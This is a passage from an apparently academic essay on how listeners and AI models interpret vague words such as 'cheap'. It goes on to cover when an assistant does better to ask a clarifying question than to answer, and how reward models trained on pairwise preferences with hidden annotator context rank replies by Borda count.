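Both models take the comparison class as given. Tessler, Lopez-Brau and Goodman (2017), in *Warm (for winter)*, worked out how a listener might infer it. Suppose someone in Maryland steps outside in winter and says "It's warm", which could mean warm for winter or warm for the year. Few winter days are warm for the year, so a speaker would rarely mean that. Many are warm for winter, so the listener should infer that meaning. If the speaker says "It's cold", the listener should infer cold for the year, because most winter days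 are cold by that standard.

A later version puts the idea like this:

L1(x, c | u, k) ∝ S1(u | x, c) × P(x | k) × P(c | k)

Here c is the comparison class and k is what the listener already knows, for example that it is winter. The equation keeps the two separate, so the listener can expect winter temperatures while imagining that the speaker is comparing the day with the whole year. *Warm (for Winter)* (Tessler and Goodman, 2022) shows that a simpler listener who merges them gets the pattern backwards. This listener judges that a basketball player is more likely to be tall than a person in general, and so takes "he's tall" to mean tall for a basketball player.

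People's choices fit the more complicated listener better. In the 2017 experiment, 262 people read short scenes and chose between two paraphrases, such as "relative to other days in winter" and "relative to other days of the year". In winter scenes, they chose the winter paraphrase more often after "warm" than after "cold", and in summer scenes the pattern reversed. Overall, they also preferred comparisons with the season to comparisons with the whole year. The team had predicted this too, because temperatures vary less within a winter than over a year, so "warm for winter" narrows down the temperature more.

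Offering people two ready-made answers could have steered them, so for the 2022 study Tessler and Goodman had them fill in the blank in "They're tall relative to other ______." They recruited 837 people, kept 750 after checks, and used 540 combinations of a thing and an adjective, including some about price, such as a cheap or expensive steakhouse, buffet or diner. About 60% of the answers named the narrow class, such as basketball players, and 40% named something else, usually a wider class such as people. The winter pattern held again. When the thing fell in the middle of the scale, as soccer players do for height, the choice between "tall" and "short" made no clear difference to which class people named.

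Some people chose comparison classes that the researchers hadn't planned for. They took an expensive chicken at a butcher's to be expensive compared with chicken at other butchers' shops, not with other meats. Parents could likewise use "cheap laptop" to mean a good price for a particular model.

Reasoning about the speaker shifts people's choices in the right direction, but much of what they do comes from habits about which categories to compare things within. Tessler and Goodman compared four versions of their model. The version based only on reasoning about what would be worth saying, with no prior preference among classes, explained 14% of the variation between items. Adding a preference for common words raised that to 22%. Adding a preference for everyday categories instead, such as "dog" rather than "animal", raised it to 71%, and adding both preferences raised it to 77%.

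The laptop request is harder than these results suggest. If a listener knows that a laptop is for video editing, "it's cheap" works like "it's warm" in winter. Such laptops tend to be expensive, so the speaker probably means cheap for video editing. This is the right reading for the video parents, but the listener can reach it only by knowing k, that the daughter edits video, which the request leaves out.

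The remaining clue is the phrase "cheap laptop". Tessler, Tsvilodub and colleagues explain in *Informational goals, sentence structure, and comparison class inference* that simple accounts of meaning take the noun next to the adjective as the comparison class, which here would be all laptops. A listener who prefers common wording would also choose all laptops, because "laptops" is a far more common phrase than "laptops for video editing". The inference then supports the school reading and doesn't help the parents who need a laptop for video editing.

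### A request isn't a statement

A more basic problem with using these models on requests is that there is no price x to infer, only the threshold. The friend at the shop window is describing a laptop whose price they know, and the listener is trying to learn that price. A parent who types "Recommend a cheap laptop for my daughter" is setting a condition for a laptop that the assistant has yet to choose.

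In the five-laptop market, the $350 threshold did badly because the friend would rarely be looking at a laptop that met it. That penalty disappears for a request, which doesn't have to be true of any particular laptop. A simple adaptation is to use the speaker's equation to calculate how likely a parent with each spending limit would be to add the word "cheap". Parents with the least money have the most reason to mention price, so a parent who can spend only $350 would add it 93% of the time, and one who can spend $1,100 would do so 12% of the time. If all five limits were equally common, a listener who heard "cheap" would now find $350 the most likely limit, at 46%, followed by $500 at 30%.

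The five limits aren't equally common. Suppose 10% of parents have a limit of $350, 40% have $500, 30% have $700, 15% have $900 and 5% have $1,100. Then $500 is again the most probable limit, at 56%. When the listener is interpreting a statement, a flat P(θ) is tolerable because market prices provide much of the information. With a request, P(θ) describes what the people who write to the assistant can spend, and it can easily outweigh the rest of the calculation. A shop could estimate it from sales records, but an annotator has to guess, probably from their own budget and those of people they know.

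The parent may not know what laptops cost, either. All these models assume that speaker and listener have the same beliefs about what is common. Qing and Franke call this too idealised even for their own experiment, in which every item was on the screen. Suppose a parent believes that laptops cost $200 less than they do. That parent would set the threshold at $300 instead of $500, and no laptop in this market costs that little. A listener who reasons from real prices would recommend the $500 machine and seem to have ignored the request. A parent who overestimates prices by $200 would be delighted with the same reply. Both parents make the request in the same words, so the listener can't tell them apart by reasoning about the words alone.

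Even if the parent has no threshold to estimate, as may be the case on MacFarlane's view, the same calculation can forecast which prices the parent would accept on seeing them. That forecast is more useful for a recommendation than a threshold would be. But evidence about how people interpret finished statements only weakly supports such a forecast. To test it, someone would have to show parents laptops at different prices and record which ones they accept as cheap.

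### What language models do with vague words

A language model that answers or judges requests has to interpret these words somehow, whether or not it computes anything like the three equations. In *Evaluating Statistical Language Models as Pragmatic Reasoners* (2023), Lipkin and colleagues gave language models information about how strong people were and asked them to estimate the threshold for "strong". The models' estimates resembled human estimates for several kinds of phrase, but the models struggled with negation. These models are long out of date, so the work is now mostly of historical interest.

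Tabach (2026), in *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?*, studied a task closer to a request, in which a model had to turn an instruction into a number. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, managed how an imaginary team of architects divided its time. Tabach told it that architects should spend "slightly", "somewhat" or "drastically" more time on innovation, using ten such words in all, and the model set a percentage. Each prompt ran 30 times at each of two randomness settings, for a total of 6,620 runs including a few checks.

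The ten words produced only five different median answers when randomness was at its lowest and there was no mention of how much time the architects already spent. "Slightly", "marginally", "somewhat" and "mildly" all gave 50%, while "drastically" and "dramatically" both gave 70%. The answers were in roughly the right order, except that "moderately" gave 45%, less than "slightly". Tabach suggests that the model may have taken the word as advice to keep things moderate.

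In other runs, the prompt gave the current share of time, and that number mattered far more overall than the word. The starting share scored 0.782 and the word 0.079 on a scale from 0 to 1 for how much of the variation in rank a factor accounts for. These scores come from separate tests, so they aren't parts of a single total. But the word mattered more when the starting share was 25% or lower, accounting for 65% of the variation, compared with about 13% for the starting share. Between 32% and 75%, the starting share accounted for 88% and the word for under 7%. From a start of 75%, all ten words led to a median of 80%.

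When the share was already 89%, the model sometimes refused to change it. It made small increases for the weaker words, but for "considerably", "substantially" and "significantly" it changed nothing in any of the 30 runs. It refused in 29 runs for "dramatically" but in only two for "drastically", and in the other 28 it raised the share close to its maximum. A user who swapped one of these near-synonyms for the other would usually get a very different result without knowing why.

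Some of this sensitivity to the starting point is sensible. People also adjust "warm" to the season, and a team that already spends 75% of its time on innovation has little room for a drastic increase. The grouping of the four weak words is harder to interpret. Tabach didn't test the instruction without an intensity word, so 50% may just be this model's default when asked for more.

Tabach tested one model, in one artificial task, and only with requests for increases. Tabach didn't test people, so the study doesn't show that the model understands these words worse than people do. Tabach plans to give people the same task. Earlier research that Tabach cites gives some reason to expect a difference. In a 1959 study by Norman Cliff, words such as "slightly" and "extremely" behaved like fairly stable multipliers of an adjective's strength. Other work found that the numbers language models assign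 to expressions of probability tend to differ from the numbers people assign.

An AI judge that interprets phrases as Haiku does might treat "slightly cheaper" and "somewhat cheaper" as the same request. That would do no harm if most people also use the two phrases interchangeably. Otherwise, the judge would give equal scores to a $20 saving and a $60 one even though the person asking clearly preferred one of them.

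## When is a clarifying question better than an answer?

However well an assistant reasons about the word "cheap", it ends up with probabilities for what the parent meant, not certainty. It still has to choose a reply. The best choice depends on how much each reply would help each kind of parent and how much of their time it would take:

value of a reply = Σ P(reading) × benefit under that reading − cost of the user's time

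P(reading) is the share of people sending this request who intend that reading. The benefit runs from 0 for a useless recommendation to 1 for the right one. A judge can be right or wrong about this value, so it can be used to test judges as well as assistants.

### Four replies to the same parent

Suppose a guess is worth 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. A clarifying question gets every parent the right laptop but costs 0.2 in time, so it is worth 0.8. An Overton response costs 0.25, so it is worth 0.75. An answer with a stated assumption is worth 1 if right and 0.3 if wrong, since some parents will correct it. (These values are invented, and they already include the cost of the parent's time.)

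| Reply | School parents | Video parents | Average at 60/40 | Average at 90/10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess | 1 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Stated assumption | 1 | 0.3 | 0.72 | 0.93 |
| Overton response | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Clarifying question | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The assistant should ask when 60% of parents mean school work, but above about 71% (at 90%, for example), it should recommend the school laptop and state its assumption. Even at 60%, the Overton response is the better choice if a question is worth 0.7 instead of 0.8. A judge that always or never rewards questions will therefore be wrong about many requests.

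The bare guess never scores best here, because stating an assumption has no penalty when the assumption is right. If the extra sentence reduced the response's value to the parent by 0.02, the bare guess would score best when more than about 94% of parents meant school work. That seems reasonable, because users don't need to be told about obvious assumptions, such as that the laptop should have a keyboard.

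### What the parent's reply could change

Decision theorists in the 1960s worked out how much to pay for information before acting. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, turn their principle into a rule for AI assistants. Write b for the assistant's beliefs about what the user wants, θ for one possible want, and U(θ, a) for the worth of reply a to someone who wants θ. The value of replying now is that of the best available reply:

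V(b) = max over a of Σ b(θ) U(θ, a)

The value of asking question q is the average improvement on this once the user has answered:

VoI(q) = Σ P(y | q, b) V(b_y) − V(b)

Here y is a possible answer and b_y is what the assistant would believe after hearing it. The assistant asks only if VoI(q) is greater than the cost of the question.

With a 60/40 split between two possible uses of the laptop, V(b) would be 0.6 if the assistant could only ask or guess. Knowing the use would raise the value to 1, so asking would gain 0.4, or 0.2 after subtracting the penalty for asking. But the assistant can also give an Overton response, which raises V(b) to 0.75 and reduces the net gain from asking to 0.05. An annotator who compares a question only with a guess therefore overestimates the benefit of asking.

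*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) extends a classic proof that free information never makes the best available choice worse on average. This holds because an assistant can always ignore the parent's answer and give the reply it would have given anyway. It gains only if some possible answer would change its reply, so asking "What colour does she like?" doesn't help if every suitable laptop is grey. The proof assumes that the assistant's probabilities are right and that asking changes nothing except what the assistant knows.

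The team built REVOIR, an assistant that estimates these values by having a language model imagine possible users and their answers. In one test, it planned cooking tasks for simulated users with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. It satisfied about half of the preferences without any example users to learn from. An assistant that asked a question at every opportunity did about equally well but asked eleven times as many, so most of its questions helped very little.

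### When only the price limit is missing

Now suppose the assistant knows that the laptop is for school work but not how much the parent will spend. The limit is equally likely to be $300, $400 or $500, and each $100 of error lowers the recommendation's value by 0.1. A recommendation at $400 is right for a third of parents and off by $100 for the others, so it is worth (0.9 + 1 + 0.9) / 3, or 0.93. Asking is still worth 0.8. Even if the parent answered instantly and without effort, asking could improve the result by only 0.07.

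Measured in bits, the assistant's uncertainty is greater about the budget than about the use. Three equally likely budgets give 1.58 bits of uncertainty, while a 60/40 split between two uses gives 0.97. An assistant that asks whichever question would most reduce its uncertainty would therefore start with the budget, although the answer hardly matters.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compared REVOIR with a version that pursued certainty in this way. Both used Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, to answer ambiguous factual questions, while another language model played the user. REVOIR's best correctness score was 0.55 out of 1, after an average of 5.6 clarifying questions. The other version asked as many as nine and never passed 0.54. The difference in correctness is tiny, but a real user would have preferred fewer questions.

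Whether the assistant should ask depends on how the value of its answer falls as the error grows. If any laptop that missed the limit in either direction were useless, the $400 recommendation would be worth only 0.33 and the assistant should ask. A hard ceiling gives it less reason to ask. If a laptop over the limit is worth nothing and one under it loses 0.1 for each $100, the assistant can recommend a $300 machine, which is worth 0.9, provided that a decent one exists. The assistant therefore has more reason to ask instead of answering when the possible error is large and all-or-nothing than when it is small and graded. This is why the unmentioned video editing deserves a question more than the vague "cheap" does.

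The stakes matter for the same reason. Dong and colleagues gave one assistant 1 point for identifying an animal and 10 for a correct medical diagnosis. An assistant that asks questions until it is 80% confident, for example, would treat both tasks alike. Their assistant took the points into account. Across these tasks and two others, in shopping and travel, it matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 combinations of task and penalty per question. However, the researchers supplied the points and penalties, while a judge of everyday requests has to estimate both.

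### Whose effort counts

The parent saved some typing by keeping the request short, but has to do part of that typing anyway to answer a question. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986), in *Referring as a collaborative process*, argued that people in conversation try to minimise their combined effort, from the first attempt at a phrase until both accept it. They called this the principle of least collaborative effort. Speakers could often avoid a question by saying more at the start, but they may be in a hurry, the full description may be too complicated to follow, or they may not know what the listener needs. For example, a parent who doesn't know that video editing needs a more powerful machine has no reason to mention the editing.

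Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs tested this with pairs of students separated by a screen. One student described twelve abstract figures so that the other could put a matching set of cards in the same order, and they repeated the task six times. In the first round, the listeners asked for more description on 36% of the figures. By the fifth round, the pairs had agreed on names such as "the ice skater", and the listeners asked for more on 1%. An assistant that remembered an earlier conversation about the daughter's films should also need to ask less.

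The listeners usually pinpointed the problem, with questions like "Putting a shoe on?" or "Kind of standing up?", instead of just saying "What?" An assistant can do the same by asking a parent "Is it for school work or something heavier?", which the parent can answer in two words. "Could you give me more details?" leaves the parent to work out which details matter. If the precise question scores 0.8, the general one might score 0.7, which is low enough for the Overton response to score higher.

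Davies (2006) coded how much effort people put into their utterances in dialogue, and found more support for the idea that speakers minimise their own effort than for the idea that they minimise the combined effort of speaker and listener. If that is right, a short request may show only that the parent wanted to type less. The benchmark still holds, because it counts the burden on the user whether or not people naturally try to save each other effort.

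Piantadosi, Tily and Gibson (2011), in *The communicative function of ambiguity in language*, offer a more general reason for leaving things unsaid. They argue that an efficient language will look ambiguous out of context because its speakers leave out what the context already supplies. They write H[M] for the uncertainty about a speaker's meaning and H[M|C] for the uncertainty that remains once the listener knows the context. If the context is informative about the meaning, H[M|C] is smaller than H[M], so the speaker needs fewer words. For example, a shop assistant who can see the daughter's camera bag hardly needs to be told about video editing.

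The argument depends on speaker and listener having similar expectations and being equally able to use the context. An assistant that has never met the family doesn't meet that condition, so the parent's request may leave out too much for it, even if the same request would be efficient in a shop.

The penalty for asking a question can determine whether asking scores higher than answering. REVOIR's question-answering tests penalized a message only when it passed a word limit, typically 100 words for the user to read or 50 to write, so a one-line question carried no penalty. That seems too generous, because the user still has to wait and reply. For AI agents working through long tasks, Pu and colleagues also count the interruption to the person supervising, the delay while the work is blocked, and the loss of trust if the agent asks too much.

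People roughly follow this kind of reasoning when they choose for themselves. In *Act or Clarify?* (Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues, 2026), 125 people imagined situations such as a customer walking into a bar and asking what drinks there are. Participants could name only the soft drinks, name only the cocktails, list everything or ask what the customer wanted. With eight options, they asked more often when they had no idea which kind the customer preferred. With four, the same uncertainty made no clear difference to how often they asked, and they mostly dealt with it by listing everything, an Overton response that takes little effort when there are only four drinks.

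A further experiment, with about 120 participants, suggests that people are less sensitive to the stakes. The participants read instructions such as "Get me a pot from the cabinet!" and rated how likely they were to ask which one. A second cabinet raised the rating by about 20 points out of 100, but a third added nothing. Raising the stakes, for example from opening the wrong cabinet to breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer, added only about 4 points. The scenarios were hypothetical, and people might be more careful in real ones. Still, an annotator with the same instincts would give too little extra credit to a question that prevents a serious mistake.

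### How users respond to questions

A clarifying question also changes how people treat the reply that follows. In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 180 people used an assistant for everyday decisions such as choosing a smart lock or a flat. Half answered two clarifying questions before each recommendation, and the other half got the recommendation straight away. Everyone saw three recommendations, two of which broke a stated requirement. For example, the assistant might ask whether the user wanted to install the smart lock personally, then suggest one that fit that preference but would miss the one-week deadline.

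| | Questions first | No questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reviewing a reply | 55 seconds | 81 seconds |
| Correct replies accepted unchanged | 76% | 61% |
| Faulty replies accepted unchanged | 52% | 39% |

People who had answered clarifying questions felt better understood and more satisfied, although their general trust in the assistant was no higher. They were also worse at catching mistakes in the parts the assistant had asked about, accepting 60% of replies with a fault there and 43% of replies with a fault elsewhere.

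Some of the extra acceptance was deserved, because replies that followed questions matched the user's stated preferences, while the other group's replies were based on preferences picked at random. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of a better fit from that of feeling understood. But fitting the user's taste doesn't correct a faulty reply. On these figures, 13 more users in every 100 would accept a faulty reply after a question. If one final reply in ten had a serious fault, this would lower the value of asking by only about 0.01. If two in three did, as in the experiment, it would lower it by about 0.09, and the Overton response would score higher at 60/40. The proof that free information never hurts doesn't cover this case, because the question changes the user's behaviour as well as the assistant's knowledge.

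Satisfaction ratings would not show when a clarifying question helps a bad recommendation get accepted. *Clarifying the Path to User Satisfaction* (2024) counts a question as useful if it leads to higher user satisfaction. By that standard, Zheng and colleagues' questions were useful even when they had this effect.

Older studies of search suggest that people can be patient with clarifying questions. In *An Empirical Study of Clarifying Question-Based Systems* (2020), users of an experimental product search answered between 11 and 21 questions on average, and 66–84% found the system helpful. Most continued until they reached the product, though some gave up because they were tired or the questions were irrelevant. Because these users were taking part in an experiment, ordinary shoppers may be less willing to answer that many questions.

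Evidence from ordinary web searches is harder to interpret. *Analyzing and Learning from User Interactions for Search Clarification* (2020) reports 16.6% less dissatisfaction in sessions where people used a clarifying question than across the search engine as a whole. But the people who chose to use the question may have differed from those who ignored it, and the researchers warn that the comparison isn't fully representative. Web searchers can also skip the question and go straight to the results below it, as *Conversational Information Seeking* (2022) points out. A chatbot that replies with only a question gives the user nothing else to use.

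### When the user can't answer

At 60/40, asking beats the Overton response by just 0.05, so it doesn't take much trouble to cancel the advantage.

| What happens after the question | Share of parents at which asking loses its lead |
|---|---|
| The parent doesn't know, and gets both recommendations anyway | 20% |
| The parent leaves without answering | 6% |
| The parent answers wrongly and gets the wrong laptop | 5% |

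A parent who doesn't know the answer gets an Overton response worth 0.75, minus 0.2 for having been asked the question, which leaves 0.55. If a fifth of parents don't know, the average value of asking is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.55 = 0.75.

Wrong answers from users do the most damage, and they may be fairly common. In the 2020 product-search experiment, 12–17% of users' answers contradicted the description of the product they were seeking. A parent is less likely to be wrong about how a daughter spends her evenings than about a product's features, but 5% leaves little room for error.

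Assistants can at least avoid questions that are hard to answer. *Learning to Ask Good Questions* (2018) presents a method for ranking clarifying questions by how useful their likely answers would be, using posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange. The method gives a lower rank to questions so specific that the person is likely to say "no" or "I do not know". "Does she need a dedicated graphics card?" is probably one of these, since a parent who could answer it would hardly need the assistant's advice. "What is your limit?" may be another, if MacFarlane is right that people often haven't set one.

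Other users may want more than one answer. In the web-search study, people clicked on several suggested answers in 7.3% of cases where they used a clarifying question. A parent who is still deciding whether to encourage the film-making might prefer to see both laptops, and would then find both halves of the Overton response useful.

### Readings the assistant can't act on

A clarifying question is also less useful if the assistant couldn't do anything with the user's reply. In *What Is a Clarification?*, Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026) use the example "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 one. They define a question's world ambiguity as the number of correct answers it allows, and its model ambiguity as the number of those answers that a particular model can give. For a model that knows only the 2016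 film, the snake question has a world ambiguity of two but a model ambiguity of one.

One proposed rule depends on model ambiguity, or how many correct answers the model can give. The model should decline if it can give none, answer if it can give one, and ask a clarifying question if it can give two or more.

To apply the rule, a developer has to find out which answers a model can give. Tang and colleagues' method, CircleClar, first prompts the model several times to list every plausible answer. For each one, the model rewrites the question so that only that answer fits, for example by adding "in the 1967 animated film". The model then answers the rewritten question several times, and CircleClar keeps the original answer only if the model gives that answer again often enough, which removes many invented answers. CircleClar recovered the right set of answers best in seven of the twelve pairings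 of a model with a dataset.

CircleClar also did better in most settings than prompting a model to choose between answering, asking and declining. The researchers used their own rule to decide which choice was correct, so the result shows that CircleClar helps a model follow that rule, but it doesn't show that users are better off as a result.

The laptop example partly supports the rule. If the assistant can recommend a laptop for school but not for video editing, asking would help only the school parents, so its value would be 0.6 − 0.2, or 0.4. Recommending a school laptop and stating the assumption would still be worth about 0.72, if the video parents learn that they should look elsewhere. The assistant should answer, as Tang and colleagues propose, but it should also state its assumption. Someone thinking of the 1967 film needs to see the words "in the 2016 film" next to Scarlett Johansson's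 name. A model may be able to add those words even if it can't name the other actor, because it can identify a reading without being able to answer it. CircleClar does not count such readings.

The rule also ignores how likely each reading is, as Tang and colleagues acknowledge. If 99% of parents meant school work and the assistant could serve both groups, the rule would still require a question, although an answer with a stated assumption would be worth 0.99. It would also require one if possible limits of $300, $400 and $500 each led to a different laptop. Counting the readings is therefore useful for ruling out pointless questions, but it is a poor way to decide whether the others are worth the user's time.

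### Corrections and actions that can't be undone

A question takes up every parent's time, while only the parents whom the assistant has misread need to spend time on a correction. Suppose that correcting a stated assumption takes as much effort as answering a question, and that every misread parent does it. A wrong assumption is then worth 0.8 instead of 0.3, and the average for a 60/40 split rises to 0.92. The assistant should then answer first and let the parents correct it.

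REVOIR makes this comparison explicitly, because its estimate of the value of answering includes the information a correction would provide. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues let the simulated users correct wrong answers, REVOIR with Llama-3.1-8B needed fewer questions and corrections in total than before, while the other methods needed more. But the simulated users were supposed to correct every wrong answer, and real people are less reliable. Even without clarifying questions, Zheng and colleagues' participants accepted 39% of faulty replies unchanged. If 39% of parents whose request was misread did the same and ended up with a useless laptop, the stated assumption would be worth 0.795, almost exactly as much as asking. A clearly worded assumption should do better, since parents would know what to check.

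None of this helps if the assistant has already bought the laptop and the shop won't take it back. Suppose a wrong purchase is worth −L, to account for the lost money. Buying without asking is better than a question worth 0.8 only if the probability of buying the right laptop is above (0.8 + L) / (1 + L). The assistant needs to be more than 90% sure if L is 1, and more than about 97% sure if L is 5. An Overton response also becomes expensive, because it would mean buying both laptops.

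Pu and colleagues have a practical test for which missing details matter to an agent. They delete a detail from a task the agent can otherwise do, run it several times and compare how the runs end. If every run fails, the missing detail is "outcome-critical". If every run reaches the same successful end, it is "benign", and a question about it would waste the supervisor's time. The test measures how often the agent fails but not how much harm a failure does. A draft with the wrong heading and a payment to the wrong supplier could each count as one failed run, although only the payment would justify interrupting the supervisor at dinner.

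An agent can often postpone the question until just before a step it can't undo. It could compare the laptops, put one in the basket and ask before paying. By then the parent has a particular machine and price to consider, and can still easily say no.

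## What does a reward model learn when the intended reading is hidden?

The value of a reply depends on what the parent meant, but a preference pair doesn't record which reading the annotator had in mind. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects the preference labels but isn't part of the reward model's input. An annotator's income, instructions or momentary carelessness can be hidden context, and so can the assumption that a laptop is for school work.

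Their example is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions and learns from its customers' feedback. Most of the customers are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Training therefore teaches the chatbot to leave the grant out, even though every label was correct for the person who gave it. This helps the majority slightly and greatly harms the students who need the money.

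### Ranking replies by their wins

Write u(a, z) for the worth of reply a to someone with hidden context z. An annotator in that context picks a over b if u(a, z) is greater than u(b, z), and tosses a coin if the two are equal. The reward model's data contain only p(a, b), the share of all annotators who pick a. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that Bradley-Terry training then ranks the replies by their Borda count:

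BC(a) = (1/n) × Σ p(a, b)

The sum runs over the n replies that annotators might compare, so the Borda count is the average chance that a reply beats an alternative. It is named after Jean-Charles de Borda, an eighteenth-century advocate of a voting rule that gives candidates a point for each rival a voter ranks below them. Here the annotators are the voters and the replies are the candidates.

The theorem assumes unlimited data, an equal chance of comparing any two replies, and a reward model that can give any score to any reply. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) points out that in real training, developers have only a sparse sample of comparisons, and a single scoring function has to cover many different requests. But if the ranking is bad even with unlimited data, collecting more of the same labels won't improve it.

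The proof is short. Training adjusts each score until no small change would reduce the loss. At that point, leaving aside a small penalty on large scores, every reply a satisfies

Σ logistic(r_a − r_c) = Σ p(a, c)

where both sums run over the other replies c. The left side is the number of rivals that the model expects a to beat, and the right side is the number that a beats on average in the data. Now suppose that a has a lower score than b. The model must expect a to lose to b more often than it wins, and to do worse than b against every other reply, so the left side is smaller for a than for b. The right side must be smaller too. A higher score therefore always goes with more wins. *Jackpot!* (2025) repeats the proof without the penalty and reaches the same conclusion.

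The reward model therefore ranks responses correctly wherever the hidden contexts agree on which is better, a case that *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) works out. For example, if every parent prefers a laptop recommendation with correct battery figures to the same one with wrong figures, the reward model will score the correct one higher. Its ranking can be wrong when the best reply depends on the intended reading.

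### A better reply in second place

Siththaranjan and colleagues don't discuss clarifying questions, so applying their theorem to the laptop request goes beyond their paper, and the numbers are again invented. Suppose the three possible replies are a guess that recommends the school laptop, a guess that recommends the video laptop, and a clarifying question worth 0.8 to everyone. Each annotator judges by their own reading. The 60% who assume school work rank the school guess first, the question second and the video guess last. The other 40% rank them in the opposite order.

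| Reply | Wins against school guess | Wins against question | Wins against video guess | Total | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School guess | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Question | 0.4 | – | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Video guess | 0.4 | 0.4 | – | 0.8 | 0.4 |

The school guess gets the highest score, although the clarifying question is worth more on average. Solving the equation gives scores of about 0.27 for the school guess, 0 for the question and −0.27 for the video guess. Training on even this small a gap can make a model habitually guess school instead of asking.

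If a share p of the annotators assume school work, the totals are 2p for the school guess, 1 for the question and 2(1 − p) for the video guess. The school guess overtakes the question once p passes 50%, but its average value doesn't catch up with the question's until p reaches 80%. So when between 50% and 80% of the annotators assume the more likely reading, the reward model ranks a guess above the question, even though the question has the higher average value.

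Raising the quality of the question doesn't help. Even if the question were worth 0.99, school annotators would slightly prefer the guess, and their slight preference would count as much as a video annotator's strong one. The Borda count uses only the order in which annotators rank the three responses, and every annotator would still rank the question second.

Overton responses do even worse. Suppose the candidates are the school guess, the same recommendation with a stated assumption, an Overton response worth 0.75 and the question. At 60/40, the stated assumption has 1.9 wins, the question 1.8, the guess 1.5 and the Overton response 0.8. The Overton response comes last even though it has the second-highest average value, ahead of the stated assumption at 0.72. This is because the question always beats it, though only by 0.05, and the 60% who assume school work prefer either school recommendation.

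### What moves the tipping point

With three readings, the question can win. Suppose 40% of annotators have one reading, 30% a second and 30% a third, and the responses are the question and one guess for each reading. The question beats the most popular guess 60% of the time and each of the other guesses 70% of the time, for a total of 2.0. The most popular guess gets 1.5. The bias against questions is therefore worst when there are two main readings and one is somewhat more common, as with the laptop.

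Adding a reply that nobody wants can also help the question. For example, a fourth reply could recommend a toaster, which is useless to both groups. The question always beats the toaster, but at 60/40 the school guess beats it only 80% of the time, because video annotators find the two equally useless and choose between them at random. The question and the school guess now both total 2.0, so the tipping point has moved from 50% to 60%.

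Oddly, the toaster reply affects the choice between two other replies. Voting theorists call this a violation of independence of irrelevant alternatives, and *AllotNet* (2026), a study of how to allocate humanitarian aid, lists it among the drawbacks of learning from pooled preferences. At 55/45, the school guess would beat every other reply in a head-to-head vote and still rank below the question. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) counts this kind of result as a failure of the Borda rule. Here the failure would happen to help the parents, since the question is the better reply.

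Assistants seldom produce replies as bad as the toaster, so developers can't rely on it. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) drops the assumption that all replies are equally likely to appear in a comparison, so wins against common replies count for more. If only 10% of the sampled replies were toasters and the other three had 30% each, the tipping point would be about 54%.

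Majority voting makes the problem worse. Zhang and colleagues note that developers commonly collect several labels for each pair and keep only the majority's choice. If five annotators judge a pair and each has a 60% chance of assuming school work, at least three of them will assume it 68% of the time. The school guess's total rises from 1.2 to about 1.37, and its score lead over the question nearly doubles, from 0.27 to 0.52. With the toaster included, majority voting would break the 60/40 tie in favour of the guess.

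Inconsistent annotators, by contrast, can improve the ranking. Gölz and colleagues assume that a person prefers a to b with probability logistic(β × [u(a) − u(b)]), where a higher β means more consistent choices. The labels then reflect how strong each preference is. With β at 5, school annotators pick the school guess over the question 73% of the time, because they gain only 0.2 from it. Video annotators gain 0.8 from the question and pick it over the school guess 98% of the time. At 60/40, the question now has 1.25 wins, the school guess 1.04 and the video guess 0.70. The school guess ranks first again only when β reaches about 10.

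The trace is too weak to rely on. Gölz and colleagues show that if each user supplies one comparison, every training method has cases in which it achieves only about 2/β of the best possible average value, which is a fifth when β is 10. Ordinary reward-model training can do worse, and DPO is equivalent to it in their analysis. They favour Nash learning from human feedback, which trains an assistant to be hard to beat in head-to-head votes and has a better worst case. But with perfectly consistent annotators and a 60/40 split, the school guess beats both of the other replies, so the assistant would still guess instead of asking the question.

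### Asking how good a reply is

If the question were worth 0.5 instead of 0.8, the school guess, at 0.6, would be the better reply. But every annotator would still rank the three replies in the same order. If the annotators are consistent, every label would therefore stay the same, so no algorithm could learn from these labels whether asking is a good idea.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that this is a general limit on learning from comparisons with hidden context. They also identify an exception, in which the Borda count and the average value give the same ranking because the hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to each reply independently. The exception doesn't cover different readings of a request, since a change of reading lowers the value of the school guess from 1 to 0 and leaves the question at 0.8.

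In *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025) give a similar example with three requests that a model can't tell apart and three strategies for answering them. One strategy, which they call a "compromise candidate", isn't the best for any of the requests but has the highest total value. It doesn't win the Borda count. Their wider result covers any algorithm that uses only comparisons, even with unlimited, error-free data. One makeshift solution they mention is to tell annotators to reward the desired behaviour, but this works only if the developer already knows what that behaviour is.

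Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that the Borda count also gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences. In the laptop example, suppose the video annotators all claimed to prefer the question to the video guess. The question's total would rise to 1.4 and beat the school guess's 1.2. The video annotators would then get a reply worth 0.8 to them instead of one worth nothing. This lie would raise the average value for everyone, but other annotators could lie in the same way to get a reply that lowers it.

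An honest way to convey strength of preference is to ask for ratings. If annotators rate each reply from 0 to 1, a developer can train a reward model by least squares, choosing the score that minimises the average squared error. For the school guess at 60/40, that means minimising

0.6 × (r − 1)² + 0.4 × r²

which gives r = 0.6, the average value. The question gets 0.8 and the video guess 0.4, so the ranking is right. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that least-squares training always recovers the average in this way.

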